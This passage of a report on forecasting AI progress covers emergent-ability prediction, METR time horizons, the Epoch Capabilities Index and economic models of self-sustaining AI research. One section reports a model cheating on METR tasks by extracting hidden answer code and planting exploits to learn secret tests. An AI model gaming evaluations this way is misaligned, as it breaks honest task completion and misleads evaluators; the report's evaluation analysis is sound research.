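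But in most of these tests, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break. A break further ahead may have no detectable effect on the data available. For example, suppose c = 1 and two curves are compared at half the scale where they break. With a gradual break (f = 1), the last factor has already lowered the reducible error by 33%. With a sharp break (f = 0.1), the reduction is only 0.01%, which no experiment would detect. The formula can therefore fit a sudden jump very well afterwards even if it could not have predicted it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also treats these extrapolations as inherently uncertain.

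In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model scores at chance. They found that finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They finetuned snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to how the point at which the ability appears shifts with the number of examples. They extrapolated the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, then checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

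Snell and colleagues could predict the jump from models with 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. On the CommonsenseQA and CoLA benchmarks, the leads were only 1.9-fold and 2.3-fold. If training compute grows 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, these leads amount to between five and eleven months. The standard for success was also lenient, since a prediction passed if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, though many were much closer. In the illustrative scaling law of the previous section, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes 4.4 times as much compute. For comparison, they cite a 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI achieved for abilities already above chance.

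In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, without training any models themselves. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and a single factor for general capability explained nearly 80%. Within each family, this general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted S-shaped curves to predict performance on harder tasks from the factors. Curves fitted to models weaker than Llama 2 7B predicted several supposedly emergent abilities in stronger models, and curves fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

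This method predicts GPT-4's agent performance from GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so forecasting a date also requires knowing when a model with such scores will exist. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is. Because this practice changes over time, it also makes old and new models harder to compare.

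*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the benchmark easier for the small models instead of training them further. The researchers show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. With help, models that score zero unaided score above zero. More help has much the same effect as more scale, so a single formula covers both. Setting the help to zero in that formula gives a forecast for a larger model working alone.

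They tested the method on Delphi, a series of models built with one training recipe at increasing amounts of compute. They predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%, using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. The prediction from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

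A 1,000-fold lead corresponds to more than four years of growth in training compute, which makes this by far the most impressive of the forecasts from near-zero scores. But the Delphi models all share one recipe, while frontier developers change theirs constantly. The result also depended on repeated training runs, since the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 with only one run at each size. And the method needs a correct worked solution to reveal, which is available for school maths problems but not for an open problem in AI research.

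Another approach is to look inside the model for a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the ability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that precursors in small models can be used to predict when an individual training run will acquire an ability. A simple rule based on the training loss ranked the runs about equally well, but it typically gave only 50 training steps of warning. The precursor approach works only for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified, and Howe doesn't claim it is ready for frontier models.

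### Two benchmarks that went from almost nothing to high scores

Recent scores on hard benchmarks are a practical test of how much warning there is before an ability appears. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

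The last figure, 62.7%, is the one to use for the trend. It comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) stresses that the difference between the two scores was not progress over time.

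This rise looks sudden in percentage points, but the odds of success grew at a fairly even pace. They rose about 86-fold in the first four months, or roughly threefold a month, and then almost fourfold in the next six weeks. A forecaster who extended this trend in the odds in late July would have predicted about 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%. This calculation was made in hindsight from three models, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. In March, the forecaster would have had a score near zero and no trend to extend.

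Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of especially difficult mathematics problems, rose similarly over a longer period. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But Epoch had switched to a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the gain may come from these corrections, since a faulty answer key can mark a correct solution wrong, but they are unlikely to account for most of a 93-point rise.

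The Epoch Capabilities Index had no comparable jump over the same period. Scores on a single benchmark can rise from near zero to near perfect while overall progress continues at its usual pace, so these jumps are poor evidence that a takeoff has begun.

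## What task-length and benchmark trends show

A single benchmark shows a trend for only a year or two, from the first models that score above zero to the first that score near 100%. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover a longer period, and both have risen faster since 2024. But METR's early 2026 test suite is too easy to measure the newest models reliably, and data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest much shorter horizons on real research work.

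### From human working time to a horizon

METR first times people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives one very slow person less weight than the ordinary mean would. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

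P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives P = 0.8.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart, as they are for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. On such a shallow curve, a small improvement in success rates lengthens the horizon considerably. If the model's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60%, and its odds on all other tasks improved by the same factor,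 its horizon would double.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be one coherent job, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

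### The series and its doubling time

The version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last two are later readings:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
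| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (early version) | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models in the table are probably somewhat too high. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. The choice of period makes a much larger difference to the trend:

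| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

These three fits use overlapping data, and all of them predate the correction. The shortest doubling time is short partly because its fit starts at the end of a slow stretch. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, hardly longer than that of GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. The horizon then doubled six times in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5.

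The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its old task suite with the new one, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and estimates for recent ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from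 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Frontier models crossed the easy stretch in 2024, so part of the 89-day doubling time probably reflects the tasks' uneven difficulty. But progress also sped up above that stretch. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Opus 4.5 reached eight times that in just under a year, doubling about every four months, compared with every six and a half months on the long-run trend.

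### Where the measurement breaks down

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of them and uses estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives this as a reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ten percentage points of success on 31 tasks is about three tasks. When success falls as slowly with task length as it does for Opus 4.5, a ten-point gain at every length doubles the horizon. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

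More long tasks would help, but timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

Cheating also makes task horizons hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. Its estimated horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs. The lowest estimate counts them as failures and the highest counts them as successes.

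The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or some 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects the estimate more than a year of model development likely would. Treating cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest work. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability.

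METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. In November, an update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

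Those results bear on an older objection by Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists ways they differ from real work: a computer scores all of the tasks automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and he concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or become dangerous. His criticism is a fair warning about the level of time horizons, since METR itself expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It is less convincing about their growth, because METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels.

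### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need human times. It rests on the method that Ho and colleagues used to put many benchmarks on a common scale. Each model has one ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

score = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is its slope and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

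Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 160 would score 88%. The benchmark distinguishes well between models in that range and poorly outside it, so the index needs harder benchmarks as models improve. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen 0 and 1.

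In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its data ended in December 2025. The best score has risen at close to that pace since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier.

In a later and more careful test, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best predicted subsequent scores. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI found the same pattern in METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and in an index of mathematics benchmarks.

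A fourth index, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for those conditions. The index also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would have been hard to detect. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the speed-up may be narrower than it appears from the headline numbers. The three indices that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

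Forecasters now use the index to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index in a similar way to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relationship between the two benchmarks holds beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

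### Naam's case against the charts

Naam argues that these extrapolations fail in AI research, where they matter most. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own researchers gave to AI agents. He derives 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI from these rates. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, overestimates horizons on real tasks by more than a hundredfold. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

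OpenAI's own figures make it possible to check part of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, describes the method. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task ended and estimates how long a person would have taken. The charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for two bands of task length. The last two rows below apply METR's formula to those rates, taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale:

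| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, and the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in that time. It doubled every five months, which is between METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023. So the growth inside OpenAI looks slow at 80% reliability and fairly normal at 50%.

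The estimates in the 80% row are also less reliable, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

Something similar had happened on METR's benchmark. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons were no longer growing at the same rate, and some suspected noise in the 50% figures. One commenter's rule is that reliability matters more when failure has serious consequences or success is hard to check. By that rule, a 50% success rate may be good enough for a small coding experiment, where the researcher can run the code to check it, but not for launching a large training run.

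The gap in levels may partly reflect whose time is measured. METR's times are for capable newcomers who know only the project's instructions, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for such an expert, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. The benchmark figure in the comparison is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. Even a large gap, if constant, only delays the point at which real tasks reach a given length, and a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings. Naam accepts this, so his argument depends on the claim of slow growth.

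The best reply to that claim is that the mix of OpenAI's tasks can change, because researchers choose what to delegate. The September post reports that they handed over higher-level and longer tasks over the year. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, a flat success rate could hide a large improvement. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns of such changes in its November figures. But the bias could also run the other way, because researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle badly and stopped delegating them, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

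The same article reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI since August 2025, so their progress on benchmarks has not slowed. That doesn't answer Naam's argument that benchmark scores no longer track performance on real work.

He is right about the level, and OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests why a single horizon describes research poorly. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR had also found that agents do worse on messy tasks and much worse when people judge the result as a whole, which supports him. But his claim about growth rests on a few months of data, at the reliability level where those data are most sensitive. Testing each new generation of models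 on the same set of real research tasks would settle more of this than further argument about the charts.

### Extending a trend without a threshold

METR fits its trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which assumes a constant doubling time. In 2025 METR found that exponential growth fitted the data since 2019 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR did not fit a curve with a ceiling, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is, so small changes in the data would have moved the estimated ceiling enormously.

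The speed-up since then has made it harder to choose a curve. Epoch AI's pair of straight lines fit best, but several curves that keep getting steeper fit about as well on individual measures. Much of the evidence is therefore consistent with both a single speed-up in 2024 and continuous acceleration, which imply very different futures.

Epoch AI links the faster progress after 2024 to reasoning models and the changes that came with them, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computation spent on each answer. People made those changes, so the faster progress is not, by itself, evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

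The recent faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, because developers can increase reinforcement learning quickly only while it uses a small share of their computing power. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September 2026. The post also allows that progress could instead speed up if AI becomes useful enough to accelerate research.

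A trend line can't show which of these outcomes will happen, because it doesn't include how much of the research AI does. Extrapolating from GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at the long-run doubling time of 197 days gives a little under two hours for November 2025, when METR measured more than five. The extrapolation didn't account for the arrival of reasoning models, and it would fail to account for the start of a takeoff in the same way.

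## When AI research feedback becomes self-sustaining

A forecast that includes AI's contribution to research needs a model of how research effort improves software and how better software adds to research effort. Economists have adapted one from the theory of economic growth. In this model, each improvement speeds up the next above a certain threshold, and the gains fade below it. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

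### Deriving the threshold

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let R be the research effort that goes into raising it. The usual assumption is that the yearly growth rate of S depends on both:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time S doubles.

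While people do the research, R does not depend on S, and companies keep S growing by hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R, with a new value for c, gives

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the feedback equation dA/dt = kAᵖ from the start of the report, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 whenever r is.

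The parameter r measures how many times software efficiency, S, doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.4, and a company doubles its research effort once and keeps it there. The growth rate of S jumps by 62%, then falls as ideas get harder to find. It is back at its old level once S has risen 2.6-fold, which is 1.4 doublings. If people do the research, the company is left with better software and the old growth rate. If AI does it, the better software supplies 2.6 times as many researchers. That is more than the doubling that produced the gain, so growth keeps accelerating.

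This is the difference between a one-off speed-up and an acceleration that sustains itself. The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic could be either. The table shows how far apart they end up, with β set to 1 and a first doubling of S that takes six months:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 13.8 months | 39 months | 15 years |
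| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 2 months | 15 days | 1.9 years |

A takeoff doesn't require r to be above 1, because the one-off speed-up from full automation could be enormous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. If expert-quality AI needed no more computing power than today's models, it could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

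With λ at 0.7, a thousandfold rise in research effort would multiply the growth rate by about 126 at first. If r were below 1, the growth rate would then decline, but only after a very large gain. The 126-fold increase is hard to believe, mostly because research needs things besides researchers.

Crossing the threshold may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. For instance, if the low-level programs that run on the chips already reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not sped up.

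### Estimating r

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of its own research on fixed hardware, so estimates of r come from fields in which people did the research. If S and R both grow at steady rates, extra effort must just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then r is the number of times S doubles in a year divided by the number of times R does.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5× a year and research staff about 2.4×, which gives an r of 1.07. Algorithmic progress is again the main uncertainty. Published estimates of it include both 1.5× and 10× a year. With the same growth in staff, r would be about 0.5 at the lower rate and about 2.7 at the higher one.

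Most of the other estimates come from the research group Forethought and from Epoch AI. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs across several fields and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later narrowed the data to computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced Epoch AI's estimates, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess. Tadepalli lists the results alongside his own:

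| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

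Most of the central figures are above 1, but only Epoch AI's range for language models stays above it throughout.

Estimates of r have other problems besides sampling error. Chan and his co-authors point out that software and computing power grew together in the historical data, so some of the gains credited to research may have needed the extra chips. The estimates would then be too high for a world in which hardware stands still. Most estimates also use the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a model after training. Finally, most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, which would make them too low.

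Measuring research effort is no easier. Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct people who published papers in each field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, which distorts the estimate of r if those fields grew at a different rate. Economists have tested the growth formula mainly on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question here.

Chan and his co-authors nevertheless use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average its estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate, which most models of this kind rule out. With λ at 1 and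 r unchanged, the same method puts the tenfold speedup at about 23 months.

### Experiments need chips too

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for experiments, and better software does not supply more chips. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. If σ is 2, a millionfold increase in labour raises research effort about 250,000-fold.

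Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee. This implies that the two inputs are good substitutes, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. If that estimate is right, the threshold stays at an r of 1.

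The second calculation counts experiments instead of computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu assumed here that researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier model. Computing got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

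This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so progress on fixed hardware could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own.

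Neither answer is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed.

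A constant error of that size would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu accept that such a change could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but fails a simple check. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but doing so reversed the answer.

The best reply to the compute objection is that AI might learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, skill at extrapolation could remove the bottleneck only if it kept improving with the AI. More efficient algorithms would not help on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier training run by the same factor.

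Fixed hardware may also limit what new algorithms can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. In the extreme case, progress on fixed hardware would stop even if algorithms kept improving. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found such algorithms because they expected to have more compute and were looking for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

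### Tasks that stay human

Automated coding is of limited use if people still have to decide what to build. As AI makes some tasks take almost no effort, the tasks left to humans make up a growing share of the work, which economists call the Baumol effect.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both must improve fast enough for the feedback to sustain itself, and extra progress in one does not make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans soon limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

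AI could greatly increase research output even if people still had to do some of the tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline value for how well tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour would raise output over what people achieve alone by about sixfold if it covered half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90%. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, automating 90% of them would allow a tenfold increase.

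AI therefore doesn't have to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a broader model of the economy.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. From the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed people on, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return on capability of 3.45, well above the required 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency, r in the table above, is 1.07, just above 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the need for experiments.

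At Tadepalli's baseline values, capability improves fast enough if the time horizon doubles at least every 15 months or so. The horizon on METR's benchmark has been doubling about every four months, and the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data on its own research tasks doubled in about five. But the 80% horizon from the same data barely rose, and at that pace it would take almost two years to double, which is too slow. If automating research requires reliable AI, the tasks left to humans may slow progress more than his central estimate suggests.

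### Retraining time and harder ideas

A better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing research until someone trains a model with it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one cycle of this feedback loop takes the "generation time". The paper proves that capabilities can grow without limit by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it has a minimum above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

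The limit could matter early, because frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At the tenfold pace in their calculation, the field would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress during a three-month run. They say developers can get around this by improving an existing model through post-training, or by training more efficiently to reach a given capability sooner, but that it is unclear how far either approach can go. A company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner also can't use all of it to make the next model better.

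The fourth brake, ideas getting harder to find, is already in the formula as β. An estimate of r above 1 means that gains from research have so far offset its growing difficulty, but this may not continue. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, a 360-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The returns would have to stay high through a gain almost as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the one over those seven years, but without the growth in computing power that accompanied it. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but no one knows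 how much software efficiency can improve before then.

### The loop before full automation

An r above 1 is enough only when AI does all the research and the other brakes are weak. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition for the present, when AI does part of it. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

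r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The strengths multiply because each link shrinks or magnifies the gain it receives. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would double research effort. The last two terms would then multiply to 1, leaving the earlier condition, r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a rough estimate of 1 for r, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

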